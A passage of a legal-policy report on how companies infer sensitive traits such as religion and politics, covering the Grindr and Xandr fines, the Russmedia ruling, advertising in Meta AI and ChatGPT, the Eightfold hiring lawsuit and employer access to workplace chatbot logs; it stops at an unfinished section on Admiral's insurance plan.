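Grindr argued that it had never shared anyone's orientation, that keywords such as "gay" and "bi" in its data described only the app, and that using the app does not indicate a person's orientation. Some users may indeed be curious or writing an article. But Grindr markets itself as the largest social networking app for gay, bi, trans and queer people, so most outsiders would infer from the app's name alone that a user belongs to one of these groups.

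Datatilsynet, Norway's data protection authority, fined Grindr 65 million kroner in December 2021. It held that being a Grindr user "strongly indicates that they belong to a sexual minority", as quoted in ITPro's *Grindr given €6.5 million GDPR fine for selling special category user data*. Grindr lost its challenges before the Privacy Appeals Board, the Oslo District Court and, in October 2025, the Borgarting Court of Appeal. The Court of Appeal held that telling advertisers which app a person used disclosed special category data, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Borgarting Court of Appeal upheld NOK 65 million fine against Grindr* (2025).

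The Norwegian rulings apply the reasoning of the Lithuanian case, in which a partner's name revealed an official's orientation, to a single line in a bid request. That reasoning should apply at least as easily to beliefs. An app that announces Muslim prayer times would reveal about as much to bidders as Grindr does. A newspaper's app would reveal much less, even if most of its readers vote the same way. The rulings do not settle how strong the link between an app and a trait has to be.

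The harm can also involve several protected traits at once. heise online's *Data protection* mentions an American organisation that wanted to use Grindr data to report gay priests to the Catholic Church. For that purpose, an app name and a phone's movements were more useful than any advertisement the phone displayed.

### Why Grindr's consent did not cover Xandr

Because the data fell under Article 9, Xandr needed the users' explicit consent. Xandr had not asked them itself and relied on what Grindr had obtained. Until April 2020, Grindr showed new users its full privacy policy and asked them to click "Proceed". A second screen showed the words "I accept the Privacy Policy" with the buttons "Accept" and "Cancel". Anyone who chose "Cancel" could not use the app.

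Consent under the GDPR must be freely given, specific and informed. The appeal court held that Grindr's users had no genuine choice, because the app bundled consent to data sharing with access to the service. It also found that the seven-and-a-half-page privacy policy did not make clear what Grindr shared or with whom. Users who pressed "Accept" had therefore not validly consented to anything Xandr did with their data.

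Xandr argued that it had only followed Grindr's instructions and that Grindr was responsible for obtaining consent. According to *Xandr deleted Grindr records mid-probe, Norway's NOK 92m decision shows* (Rijo, 2026), the authority replied that Xandr had made its own decisions about the data and profited from them. This made Xandr a joint controller, so it shared legal responsibility for the processing and could not transfer its duties to Grindr by contract. Each joint controller must check for itself that the consent is valid and covers its own use of the data.

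Finn Myrstad of the Consumer Council concludes that surveillance-based advertising can hardly be lawful if consumers can't give meaningful consent to it. But the decision still allows a company that obtains valid consent to hold an auction. In practice, to give that consent, a person would have to understand what a long list of unfamiliar companies will do with her data before the first advertisement loads. An exchange could avoid much of the problem by removing the app's name and the advertising ID from requests from sensitive apps. Bidders would then know less about what they were buying and would probably pay less.

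### A fine that took almost seven years

Datatilsynet received the complaint against Xandr on 14 January 2020, 2,453 days before the decision. *Norway took 2,453 days on Xandr* (Rijo, 2026) counts three periods, totalling 1,702 days, for which the authority's chronology lists no step. The chronology covers only correspondence, so officials may have worked on the file during those periods. The authority reduced the fine because of the delay, although the Privacy Appeals Board had already stopped granting such reductions.

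The delay also affected the evidence. Xandr knew the authority was investigating when it deleted documents about its processing of Grindr data. People whose data went out in those auctions may never learn which companies received it.

Datatilsynet based the fine on Xandr's own revenue, which capped it at €20 million. The GDPR's alternative limit is 4% of worldwide annual revenue, which for Microsoft would be billions of euros. In the Austrian Post case, by contrast, the court had considered the revenue of the whole group. Microsoft replied that the events happened before it bought Xandr in 2022 and that the interpretation of the law had continued to develop since then. Xandr had three weeks to appeal to the Privacy Appeals Board, and the press had reported no appeal by early December 2026.

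The legal basis for future cases is less secure than the result suggests. noyb's *Privacy win* (2026) warns that the European Commission's Digital Omnibus could take advertising IDs outside the GDPR by narrowing the definition of personal data. The member states rejected that definition nine days later, but their position includes the rule on pseudonymised data described earlier. A bidder that receives a number and the word "Grindr" might argue that the data are not personal data in its hands because it can't identify anyone from them. If that argument succeeded, the Norwegian reasoning would still apply to the app, but perhaps not to some of the bidders.

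### Russmedia: sensitive claims inside an advertisement

Xandr handled sensitive data to help decide who would see an advertisement, whereas in C-492/23 (*Russmedia*) the sensitive data were in the advertisement itself. In August 2018 an unidentified person posted a notice on the Romanian marketplace publi24.ro that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia, the site's owner, removed the notice within an hour of her request, but other websites had already copied it. A court in Cluj-Napoca awarded her €7,000. An appeal court then ruled for Russmedia, saying it was only a host and not liable for its users' content.

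The EU Court of Justice ruled in December 2025 that Russmedia was a controller of the data in the advertisement, even though a user had written it. *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity* (Woods, 2025) explains that the Court cited the site's terms of use, which allowed Russmedia to copy, modify and pass on the content for its own commercial purposes. The company also let people post anonymously. The Advocate General had viewed the company's role differently.

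Under the judgment, reproduced in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-492/23* (2025), the operator of an online marketplace must identify whether an advertisement contains sensitive data before publishing it, and check whether the advertiser is the person the data is about. If not, the operator must refuse to publish it unless that person has explicitly consented or another exception applies. The operator must also take security measures against copying. The EU Court of Justice's *Data protection* (2025) adds that the operator can't avoid these duties by citing the EU's exemption from liability for hosting services.

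The court repeated in its judgment that information can be sensitive whether or not it is true, and Lewis Silkin's *When an ad reveals too much* (2025) notes that the court again counted data that reveal a trait indirectly as sensitive. A notice that wrongly calls a named shopkeeper a member of an extremist party would fall under the same rule as the notice about the Romanian woman, so a platform would have to stop it before anyone complained.

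It is less clear how this would work. A marketplace has to scan every advertisement to find the few with sensitive data, yet EU law forbids imposing a general duty to monitor users' content. The Court said that the checks are not general monitoring but, as Woods observes, did not explain why. Identity checks would also make it difficult to post anonymously. A commentary on LexBlog argues that the judgment depends on the case's unusually sensitive data and severe consequences, and that courts should not extend it to all personal data. That is a fair limit on the remedy, but Woods points out that many other services have similar terms and also earn money from users' posts.

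Under *Russmedia* and the Xandr decision, a company cannot escape responsibility by blaming whoever supplied the data. The rulings are less relevant to a chatbot company that collects the data, draws the inference and sells the advertising space itself. Such a company is clearly responsible, so the dispute is about which data it may use.

### What Meta and OpenAI do with conversations

Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots* (2024) describes a Microsoft plan to base advertisements in its Copilot chatbot on the whole session instead of the latest message. If a chatbot remembers earlier sessions, the company could base advertisements on everything the user has discussed with it.

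On 16 December 2025 Meta began using people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to personalise posts and advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The rollout covered most countries but not the EU, the UK or South Korea, according to Briefly's *Meta to begin using AI chats to personalize content and ads*. South Korea had fined Meta a year earlier for sorting users into advertising topics by religion and political views.

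*Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) reports that Facebook's revised policy covers users' prompts, the assistant's responses, requested actions and feedback. It also covers what other people tell the assistant about a user, so if a woman complains to Meta AI about her brother's politics, Meta may collect information about him. *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) reports that data from Meta's other products can in turn help to personalise advertisements within its AI features.

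Meta (2025) promises not to show people advertisements based on conversations about their religious or political views, philosophical beliefs, union membership, sexual orientation, health, or racial or ethnic origin. The list is close to the one in Article 9, and Meta applies it in countries whose laws do not require it. In the United States, for example, neither California nor Colorado requires such a promise for political opinions.

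The promise has three gaps. It covers only advertisements, but Meta also uses the conversations to choose which posts people see. It covers conversations "about" a topic, which might not include a request for a halal recipe or help with a choir timetable. It also doesn't mention values. Someone who tells the assistant that she puts her family before her career has not discussed a listed topic, but an insurer or a house builder could use that information to word an advertisement. Meta also says it doesn't combine WhatsApp chats with a person's other accounts unless she has added WhatsApp to the same Accounts Center, Meta's shared settings page.

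OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT. The test began in February with adults in the United States who used the free version or the cheapest subscription. Labelled advertisements appeared below the answer, and OpenAI said they did not influence what ChatGPT wrote. The system matched them to the topic of the conversation and, if the user's settings allowed it, also used past chats and memory. Advertisers received totals, such as the number of clicks, but not anyone's conversations or memories.

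OpenAI kept advertisements away from sensitive or regulated topics and gave health, mental health and politics as examples. A rule about where advertisements appear does not by itself limit which data are used to select them. If a user discusses her faith on Monday and asks for a soup recipe on Tuesday, notes from Monday's conversation could still influence the advertisement shown below the recipe. Meta's promise addresses that risk more directly, provided that its software recognises the sensitive conversation.

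Advertisers do not receive the profile in either system, which is an improvement on the Grindr auctions, but they can still infer part of it from a click. If a company asks the system to find people who care about tradition, and a woman clicks on its advertisement and gives her name, the company can infer that the system identified her as one of them.

### What a value profile is worth to an advertiser

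The current topic of conversation is usually the best guide to what someone may buy. A person who asks which family car to choose is valuable to a car maker even if the chatbot has no other information about her. A profile of her values helps with the wording of the advertisement, since it may indicate whether to emphasise safety, fuel consumption or price. The experiments described earlier suggest that such tailoring has a modest effect on average.

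A profile is worth more when the conversation has no commercial topic, so the company has a stronger financial incentive to use the chatbot's memory when the user is not shopping. A request for help with a spreadsheet formula reveals little that an advertiser could use to target an ad. But if the memory contains "is planning a move" and "wants a quieter life", the company can sell the ad space in that conversation to an estate agent in the countryside.

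Estimates of how much web tracking adds to advertising revenue vary widely. *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising* (Johnson, Shriver and Du, 2020) found that advertisements shown to Americans who had opted out of behavioural targeting sold for 52% less on an exchange than similar ones shown to people who had not. *Online Tracking and Publishers' Revenues* (Marotta, Abhishek and Acquisti, 2019) found that a tracking cookie raised a large American media company's revenue by only about 4%. The two studies examined different sellers, and neither assigned users to tracking at random.

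In *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers*, Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues measured the benefit to advertisers instead, using a randomised experiment on Meta's platforms. Removing data from outside websites and apps raised the typical cost of gaining a customer by roughly a third. Some of the researchers worked at Meta, which has an interest in the result, but the random assignment makes this study the most convincing of the three.

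These data were mostly records of what people had looked at or bought, which predict the next purchase better than a score for how much someone values tradition does. The figures are therefore better evidence that a detailed memory is valuable than that the beliefs in it are. A company could probably keep most of the commercial benefit even if it deleted every note on religion, politics and moral convictions. Meta's decision to exclude such topics suggests that it expects to earn enough without them.

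### The Digital Services Act's ban and its gap

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online services that carry other people's content, is stricter than the GDPR about such advertising. Article 26(3) prohibits online platforms from showing people advertisements based on profiling that uses special category data, even if the user consents. Very large platforms have had to comply since 2023 and most others since February 2024. Fines for violations can reach 6% of worldwide annual revenue.

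The article takes its definitions of profiling and special category data from the GDPR, so the EU court's broad reading presumably applies here too. Applied literally, that reading would threaten nearly all behavioural advertising. A platform that selects advertisements using thousands of clicks can't be sure that none of those clicks reveals a user's religion, and it can't solve the problem by asking for consent.

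Enforcement has concentrated on clearer cases. In 2024 LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers target people in the EU by their membership of LinkedIn groups, after civil society organisations complained and the Commission asked the company for information. Membership of a group for Christian entrepreneurs, for example, is good evidence of a person's religion. Advertisers could choose such a group without LinkedIn having to infer anything about its members.

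If Meta extended its use of AI conversations for advertising to the EU, the ban would cover the resulting advertisements on Facebook and Instagram because both are online platforms. The ban would apply even if the clue came from a private chat. Meta would then have to filter out indirect clues, such as the choir timetable, as well as explicit discussion of faith.

The ban in Article 26 of the Digital Services Act probably does not cover the advertisement below ChatGPT's answer, even if ChatGPT's memory had revealed the user's religion. The ban applies only to online platforms, which the act defines as services that store information and disseminate it to the public at a user's request. An ordinary chat with ChatGPT reaches only one person. Classifying ChatGPT as a search engine would not bring it under the ban either, because the act treats search engines as a separate category. OpenAI would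 still need the user's explicit consent under Article 9 of the GDPR, but unlike Facebook, it could ask for it.

There is little reason to treat advertisements in chatbots differently from those on social networks. A person tells a chatbot more than she tells a social network, and she may trust it more because it answers her. The EU adopted the Digital Services Act in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when legislators had in mind advertisements next to posts and videos.

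The ban also allows advertising that needs no profile. If someone asks how to prepare a Passover meal and sees an advertisement for kosher wine, the system may have matched the advertisement to the question without recording or evaluating anything about her. The question may still reveal her religion, so Article 9 could apply to the processing. The risk is much smaller if the system deletes the match afterwards, but it grows if the system records that she clicked, since the click can become part of a profile.

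### Political advertising and the Commission's own campaign

For political messages, the EU added a further regulation, which has applied since October 2025. Online political advertising may use personal data to select its audience only if three conditions are met:

- The controller collected the data from the person concerned.
- The person gave explicit consent, separately, to their use for political advertising.
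- The selection does not involve profiling with special category data.

The first condition would have ruled out using Cambridge Analytica's scores for the friends of quiz takers, because those friends had provided nothing themselves. The third rules out using a list of "likely conservatives" even if everyone on it consented. It is less clear whether the third condition also rules out value profiles. For example, a party might ask people for permission to use their conversations, then show one message to those who value loyalty and another to those who value fairness. The legality of this depends on whether people's value scores, taken together, reveal their political opinions.

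The targeting rules cover only online advertising, so a party that mails leaflets to selected addresses, as Austrian Post's customers did, is bound only by the GDPR. Google and Meta stopped offering political advertising in the EU because, they said, the regulation made it too difficult. This protects people from being profiled for political advertisements on those companies' services, but small parties lose a cheap way to reach voters.

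The Commission, which proposed these rules, had itself used political targeting. In September 2023 it ran advertisements on X in the Netherlands to promote its proposal for detecting child sexual abuse material online, which critics feared would lead to the scanning of private messages. It instructed X not to show the advertisements to people interested in topics such as "Brexit", "Marine Le Pen", "Alternative für Deutschland", "Giorgia Meloni" and "Christian". X's software had to infer these interests from users' activity.

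In December 2024, after a complaint by noyb, the European Data Protection Supervisor found that the Commission had unlawfully processed data about political opinions. The Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, reprimanded the Commission but did not fine it. The GDPR does not apply to EU institutions, but their own data protection regulation contains an almost identical prohibition.

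The Commission had only excluded people from seeing an advertisement, but the Austrian court had already rejected a similar defence from Austrian Post. The exclusion also made the people most likely to object to the proposal less likely to learn that the Commission was promoting it, so they had less chance to respond. A leaflet campaign seldom has this political effect.

noyb brought a separate complaint against X, because the Digital Services Act places its duty on the platform that shows the advertisement. A keyword such as "Christian" can look harmless in an advertiser's menu. X could see which accounts the keyword selected, whereas the Commission could not, so a rule that bound only advertisers would have missed the party with the most information.

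### The companies' case for personalised advertising

Companies argue that advertising pays for services that many people could not otherwise afford. OpenAI presented its advertising test as a way to give more people access to ChatGPT with fewer usage limits. Every answer from a language model costs money to produce, and a subscription that is cheap in California is expensive in much of the world. Personalisation strengthens this argument to the extent that it raises the revenue from each user. It can also help small businesses, which can't afford to show an advertisement to a million people to reach the thousand who may want their product.

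Meta's privacy policy manager, Christy Harris, also called conversations "another piece of the input" for the system that already learns from likes and clicks. And many users may prefer a relevant advertisement to an irrelevant one.

The argument from cost supports advertising more clearly than it supports profiling people's beliefs. A chatbot can sell ads based on the user's current question, as search engines have done for decades, and the car buyer is still valuable to advertisers. The comparison with likes is weak because a like is a single click, often visible to friends, whereas a person may explain to a chatbot why she has lost her faith or no longer trusts her party. She explains this to get useful advice, and if she learns that advertisers benefit from it, she may leave it out and get worse advice.

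A reasonable compromise would let companies use the current topic to choose advertisements by default, but require them to ask separately before they use memory. Users would have a real choice only if they could refuse and still use the chatbot. Grindr's consent screen was defective because users who refused could not use the app. A company could still charge a fair price for a version without advertisements, although people who could not afford it would have less privacy.

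A 2025 Utah law bars suppliers of mental health chatbots, with narrow exceptions, from using what a person types to decide whether to show her an advertisement, which product to advertise or how to present it. Suppliers may still advertise products if they clearly label the advertisement and disclose any sponsorship. The rule is easy to apply because no one has to decide whether a message reveals a protected trait. But it covers only chatbots that offer something like therapy, or that a reasonable person would believe can offer it, and so usually does not protect someone who confides in a general assistant.

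## Employers: the Eightfold lawsuit and profiles of workers

An applicant can be turned down for a job because the employer misjudged her values, and she may never learn that anyone assessed them. In January 2026 two job applicants in California sued Eightfold, a company whose software ranks applicants for employers such as Microsoft, Chevron and Bayer. They rely mainly on the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), a 1970 US law that lets people see and dispute the reports companies sell about them. If the law applies to Eightfold, a score for someone's attitudes would come under the same rules as a record of her debts.

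### What Eightfold allegedly compiles

Erin Kistler has a computer science degree and about 19 years' experience in product and project management. In December 2025 she applied for two product manager jobs at PayPal through web pages with "eightfold.ai/careers" in the address. She did not get an interview. Kistler and Bhaumik's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026) describes how they believe Eightfold's software assessed them.

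The software compares the applicant's CV with the job description. It then calculates how well her skills and career fit the job, and how closely she resembles the hiring manager and the employer's best staff. A model trained on tens of millions of past applications turns these comparisons into a "Match Score" from 0 to 5, in half-point steps. The plaintiffs allege that employers typically review only applicants with high scores.

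All this concerns fitness for a job, although comparing applicants with existing staff may favour those who share the staff's outlook. The lawsuit also alleges that Eightfold collects social media profiles, location data and records of online activity, and uses them to profile applicants' behaviour and attitudes. This allegation is more relevant to beliefs. Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) mentions labels such as "team player" and "introvert".

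So far there is little evidence that Eightfold inferred attitudes. The plaintiffs cite its privacy policy, which mentions inferences about people's "preferences, characteristics, predispositions, behavior, attitudes, intelligence, abilities, and aptitudes". But that list nearly matches the wording of the California Consumer Privacy Act's definition of an inference, and companies often copy such lists into their policies as a precaution. The policy allows for such inferences but doesn't show that Eightfold made any about Kistler.

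### Why a score might be a consumer report

The FCRA defines a consumer report as information from a consumer reporting agency that bears on, among other things, a person's "character, general reputation, personal characteristics, or mode of living", and that someone uses to decide whether that person is eligible for credit, insurance or a job. Such an agency is a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people, for a fee, to supply these reports to others.

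The definition covers personal characteristics and has no list of protected beliefs. "Puts loyalty before fairness" describes a personal characteristic just as "probably Catholic" does, so a court would not have to decide whether a value is a philosophical belief. The plaintiffs also don't have to prove that the score was biased. The act's weakness is that it depends on who compiled the profile. An employer that builds the same profile with its own staff and data is not a consumer reporting agency.

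If the Match Score is part of a consumer report, applicants have several rights:

- The employer must tell them in a separate document that it will obtain a report, and get their written permission.
- Before rejecting them because of the report, it must give them a copy and a description of their rights.
- The agency must show them their file and its sources on request, and investigate anything they dispute.
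- The agency must follow reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy".

When a person asks to see their file, an agency does not have to disclose "risk scores or predictors", so Eightfold might have to show Kistler the facts it held about her but not the score. She would then depend on the employer's duty to give her a copy of the report before turning her down.

Wilful violations of the FCRA cost $100 to $1,000 each, which would total $10 million to $100 million for a class of 100,000 applicants. The plaintiffs also rely on a similar California law that provides for $10,000 per person, but that sum isn't available in class actions, so a class could recover only its actual losses.

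### Eightfold's answer

Eightfold argues that it is a software company, does not compile dossiers from outside sources and does not sell reports, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026). It also told the media that it does not "scrape social media and the like", according to the law firm Fisher Phillips (2026). In response, the plaintiffs again cite the privacy policy, which they say names LinkedIn, GitHub and Stack Overflow as sources.

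This dispute is partly about facts, but it also raises the legal question of when a vendor counts as a consumer reporting agency. A company that sells spreadsheet software does not become one when an employer uses the software to rank applicants, whereas a firm that runs background checks and sells the results clearly is one. Eightfold resembles the spreadsheet company if it only processes what each employer and applicant supplies, and the background-check firm if it adds information of its own.

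Its training data fall somewhere between the two. Data about other people's careers add no facts about Kistler, but there would be no score without them. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency that enforces the FCRA, said that collecting data to train a scoring algorithm could count as assembling or evaluating information. The plaintiffs quote this guidance. The bureau withdrew it in May 2025, but a judge may still find its reasoning persuasive.

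The case has since moved from a state court to the federal court for Northern California. Eightfold filed its last brief in support of dismissal in July 2026, and the press had reported no ruling by early December.

### Discrimination on a belief the employer only suspects

Consumer reporting law would let an applicant see and dispute a profile, but it would not stop an employer from rejecting her because of her religion. Discrimination law covers such rejections, and it dealt with employers' guesses about applicants long before employers used software to make them.

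In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from discriminating on the basis of religion. The leading case on employers who act on a suspicion about religion is *EEOC v. Abercrombie & Fitch* (2015). Samantha Elauf wore a headscarf to an interview at a clothes shop, and nobody mentioned religion. A manager assumed that she was Muslim and rejected her because the scarf broke the shop's dress code. The Supreme Court held that she did not have to prove that the company knew she needed a religious exception. An employer that acts to avoid making such an exception can break the law even if it has only an "unsubstantiated suspicion" that one is needed.

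Elauf was in fact Muslim. American law is less settled when the employer guesses wrong. Some federal courts have held that Title VII does not cover a religion a person is only thought to have, but the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has taken the opposite view. California's discrimination law expressly covers perceived characteristics.

The EU's Employment Equality Directive of 2000 forbids discrimination "on the grounds of" religion or belief but does not specify whose belief. Germany's equal treatment law explicitly covers employers who only assume that someone has a protected characteristic. This seems the right rule for inferred profiles, because the employer's conduct is the same whether or not the software's inference was correct.

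Political opinion is less well protected. Neither Title VII nor the EU directive covers it. In *L.F. v SCRL* (2022), the EU Court of Justice held that "religion or belief" covers religious, philosophical and spiritual beliefs, and distinguished them from political opinion. National laws fill some of the gap. France prohibits discrimination over political opinions, and Northern Ireland's fair employment law protects a person's "supposed" political opinion, which fits an inferred label. In the United States, the District of Columbia protects party affiliation and California forbids employers to control their workers' politics, but in many states a private employer can legally reject someone for being labelled a "likely Republican".

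American public employees have more protection because the First Amendment binds their employers. Jeffrey Heffernan, a police detective in Paterson, New Jersey, picked up a campaign sign for his bedridden mother. His superiors thought he was supporting the mayor's opponent and demoted him. In 2016 the Supreme Court allowed his claim, even though he had not been campaigning, because it judged the claim by the employer's motive.

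### A worked example: blank Saturdays

Suppose 1,000 programmers apply for a job. The software gives each a score for "dedication", inferred partly from when they publish code online, and marks down anyone who publishes none on Saturdays. Forty of the applicants keep the Jewish or Seventh-day Adventist Sabbath and do no work on Saturdays. The recruiter sees only applicants who were not marked down, so she never sees these forty.

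| | Marked down | Seen by the recruiter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the Sabbath | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Do not keep it | 240 | 720 | 960 |
| Total | 276 | 724 | 1,000 |

Only 10% of the Sabbath-keepers reach the recruiter, compared with 75% of everyone else. Yet no record mentions religion, and 87% of the people marked down do not keep the Sabbath. Many of them play football on Saturdays or look after their children.

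A rejected Sabbath-keeper could claim intentional discrimination, but she would have to prove that religion was a motive, and the recruiter could truthfully say he saw only a list of names. If the software had labeled her "probably observant, will not work Saturdays" and he had rejected her for that reason, she would have a case like Elauf's. Vendors therefore have a reason to sell vague scores, because an explicit label would give her much stronger evidence, even though it would be worse for her privacy.

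Her other route in the United States is a disparate impact claim, which alleges that a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) describes the traditional steps. She must first show that a specific practice caused a significant statistical disparity. The employer can then show that the practice serves a legitimate business purpose. She can still win by proving that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

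The third step looks easiest for her. An employer that needs people on Saturdays can ask applicants about their availability and consider whether it can accommodate those who can't come, while one that doesn't need them has no use for the information. The first step is much harder, because she would need to know that the score existed and how many Sabbath-keepers it had excluded, and employers rarely record applicants' religion. Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026) observes that people seldom use disparate impact in religion cases, and this difficulty may be one reason.

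*Mobley v. Workday*, a large American case about hiring software, shows that a claim can depend on proving that the software scored the applicant. The case concerns race, sex, age and disability, not religion. The court has accepted that a software vendor can be liable as the employer's agent. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, but in November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the group, saying there was no evidence that its AI had scored them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). If the Eightfold plaintiffs win, applicants scored by an outside company could get that evidence before they sue.

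The federal government now wants to make disparate impact harder to prove. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) told the EEOC that its rules on the subject were unconstitutional. The office said that selection procedures are presumed to be related to the job, and that a plaintiff's alternative must serve the employer equally well. Under that reading, an employer might defend the dedication score just by arguing that keen programmers code at weekends. The opinion binds the EEOC but not the courts, as the law firm Epstein Becker Green points out, so the Sabbath-keeper could still sue, though probably without the agency's help. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that attorneys general from 14 states responded in September that such claims remain valid.

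In the EU she would claim indirect discrimination. She must present facts from which a court may presume that the score puts people of her religion at a particular disadvantage. The employer must then prove that the score is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. In *Meister* (2012), the EU Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right under discrimination law to learn whom the employer hired instead, but that a refusal to disclose anything can count against the employer. Her right of access under the GDPR lets her request her own score, but not other people's.

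The footballer whom the software marked down for the same blank Saturdays may still have a claim, though a weaker one. In *CHEZ* (2015), the Court let a Bulgarian shopkeeper who was not Roma challenge a practice aimed at her mostly Roma district, because she suffered the same disadvantage as her Roma neighbours. That case concerned ethnic origin, and the Court has not said whether the principle extends to religion.

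### When a score counts as a decision

Rejecting a job application without human involvement is one of the GDPR's examples of a decision that Article 22 restricts. Hiring companies can argue that their software only advises and a human decides. SCHUFA, the German credit agency, used the same defence in case C-634/21. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it gave her only general information and said the lender had made the decision.

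In December 2023 the Court rejected this defence for scores on which the lender "draws strongly". Had the defence succeeded, nobody would have had to explain the refusal, because the agency would have counted as making no decision and the lender did not know how the score worked. The reasoning fits hiring well because the ruling covers scores that determine whether someone enters into a contract with a person, and a job is a contract. If a recruiter reads only the 20 highest-ranked applications out of 1,000, the software has rejected the other 980, however carefully he reads the 20.

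Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the applicant has explicitly consented. The applicant can then demand that a human reconsider it. If the decision uses special category data, it requires explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest. The ruling does not specify how strongly a recruiter must rely on a score for these rules to apply. A recruiter who reads every application but rarely departs from the ranking could argue that he makes his own decisions.

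The EU's AI Act bans emotion recognition at work, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer therefore may not use a system that scores an applicant's enthusiasm from her face or voice in a video interview. The employer may still use a language model to rate her "commitment to our values" from the interview transcript.

The act classifies hiring software as high-risk, as well as systems that evaluate workers or assign them tasks based on personal traits. Vendors will have to manage the risks and test for accuracy and bias. Employers will have to tell workers about the system and assign someone competent to oversee it. These rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. Until then, an applicant with a bad score has to rely mainly on the GDPR and discrimination law.

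### California's rules on automated decisions

California has adopted three sets of rules that are relevant to inferred traits at work. Its civil rights regulations on automated decision systems, which took effect in October 2025, apply the state's discrimination law to hiring software and define a proxy as a characteristic closely correlated with a protected one. A blank Saturday could count as a proxy if the correlation is close enough, although most people with blank Saturdays in the example were not religious. Employers must keep the systems' data for four years, which would help a plaintiff who needs it.

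The state's privacy agency has issued separate regulations for businesses covered by the California Consumer Privacy Act. From 1 January 2027, a business that lets software replace human judgement in hiring must notify applicants beforehand and explain on request how it used the software. Applicants can often opt out, but there are exceptions, including for some hiring tools the business has checked for discrimination. A business can avoid these rules by having a person make the decision, provided that person understands the software's output and has the authority to overrule it.

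A third law, SB 947, covers dismissal and discipline but not hiring. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, after vetoing an earlier version. According to Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on software for these decisions. If it relies primarily on software, a human must corroborate the result with other information, such as personnel files. The worker must receive a description of the data the system used. Mills, describing the bill shortly before it was signed, gave an effective date of 1 July 2027 and penalties of $500 per violation.

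The corroboration requirement is a stronger check than human review alone, because a manager who looks only at a score has nothing to compare it with. But it would be a poor check on a label such as "disloyal" if the supporting evidence came from colleagues who had already seen the label.

### What an employer can see in a workplace chatbot account

Employers can also obtain profiles without buying hiring software, because many now give their staff chatbots. An employee may use the same chatbot to polish a report and to ask how to tell her manager that she needs time off for a religious festival.

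According to the vendors' documentation, these accounts belong to the employer. ChatGPT Enterprise has a "Compliance API" that lets an organisation retrieve its employees' conversations. Microsoft keeps employees' questions to its workplace Copilot, and the answers, in their work mailboxes, where authorised staff can search them with the tools they use for emails in an investigation. Anthropic lets the primary owner of an organisation's Claude account export its members' conversations. A line manager can't usually open a colleague's chats at will, but the organisation can get them.

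Whether an employer can access the chatbot's memory depends on the product and its settings. An employer who has the conversations does not need that access, because another language model can write a profile from them. Switching memory off therefore stops the chatbot from accumulating a record of an employee, but an employer who keeps the chats can still create a profile.

In Europe, there are limits on how an employer can monitor employees, even on accounts it owns. A Romanian company read messages that an engineer, Bogdan Bărbulescu, had sent to his brother and fiancée from a chat account he had opened for work. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights found that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his private life, partly because they had not established whether he knew how closely his employer would monitor him. The company had banned private use, but the court held that an employer's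 instructions "cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero".

### Why consent is weak at work

An employer that wants to infer its workers' beliefs needs an exception to Article 9 of the GDPR. Explicit consent is hard to rely on, because an employee may fear losing a promotion or her job if she refuses. The EU's data protection authorities therefore consider it unlikely that workers can freely consent to monitoring. Applicants are in much the same position, since they can refuse only by giving up their chance at the job.

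The exception for duties under employment law gives employers little basis for inferring workers' beliefs. It can allow a German employer to use data on workers' religion to deduct church tax from their wages, but no employment law requires a company to estimate which of its programmers are religious.

A case in Germany shows how such records arise without any plan to profile beliefs. At a service centre of the clothing company H&M in Nuremberg, managers held friendly talks with employees returning from holiday or sick leave, then took notes on their illnesses, family problems and religious beliefs. Up to 50 managers could read some of the notes, and the company combined them with assessments of employees' work to build profiles for employment decisions. The employees found out in 2019, when a technical error opened the files to the whole company for a few hours. Hamburg's data protection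 authority fined H&M €35.3 million in 2020.

The notes were unlawful even though the employees had told their managers these things voluntarily. A workplace chatbot can gather the same kind of material from every employee at once, and its notes can include inferences about things they never told it.

In Germany, an employer needs the agreement of the elected works council before it introduces technology capable of monitoring workers' behaviour or performance. The council can insist that the employer not use chat logs to evaluate staff, whereas a worker who objected alone would draw attention to herself. But the council can't waive workers' protection under Article 9 of the GDPR. In December 2024 the EU Court of Justice held in C-65/23 that agreements between employers and works councils must comply with the GDPR's general rules, including those on special category data, and that courts can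 fully review whether they do.

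## Insurers: Admiral's plan to price from Facebook posts

In November 2016 the British insurer Admiral was about to offer young drivers cheaper car insurance if they let its software judge their personality from their Facebook posts. Facebook blocked the plan on launch day, so no regulator or court had to rule on it. Admiral wanted to know how organised and overconfident a driver was, and data protection law lists neither trait as sensitive. Lawmakers and supervisors have since written rules that address such data but leave large gaps.

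### What Admiral looked for in posts

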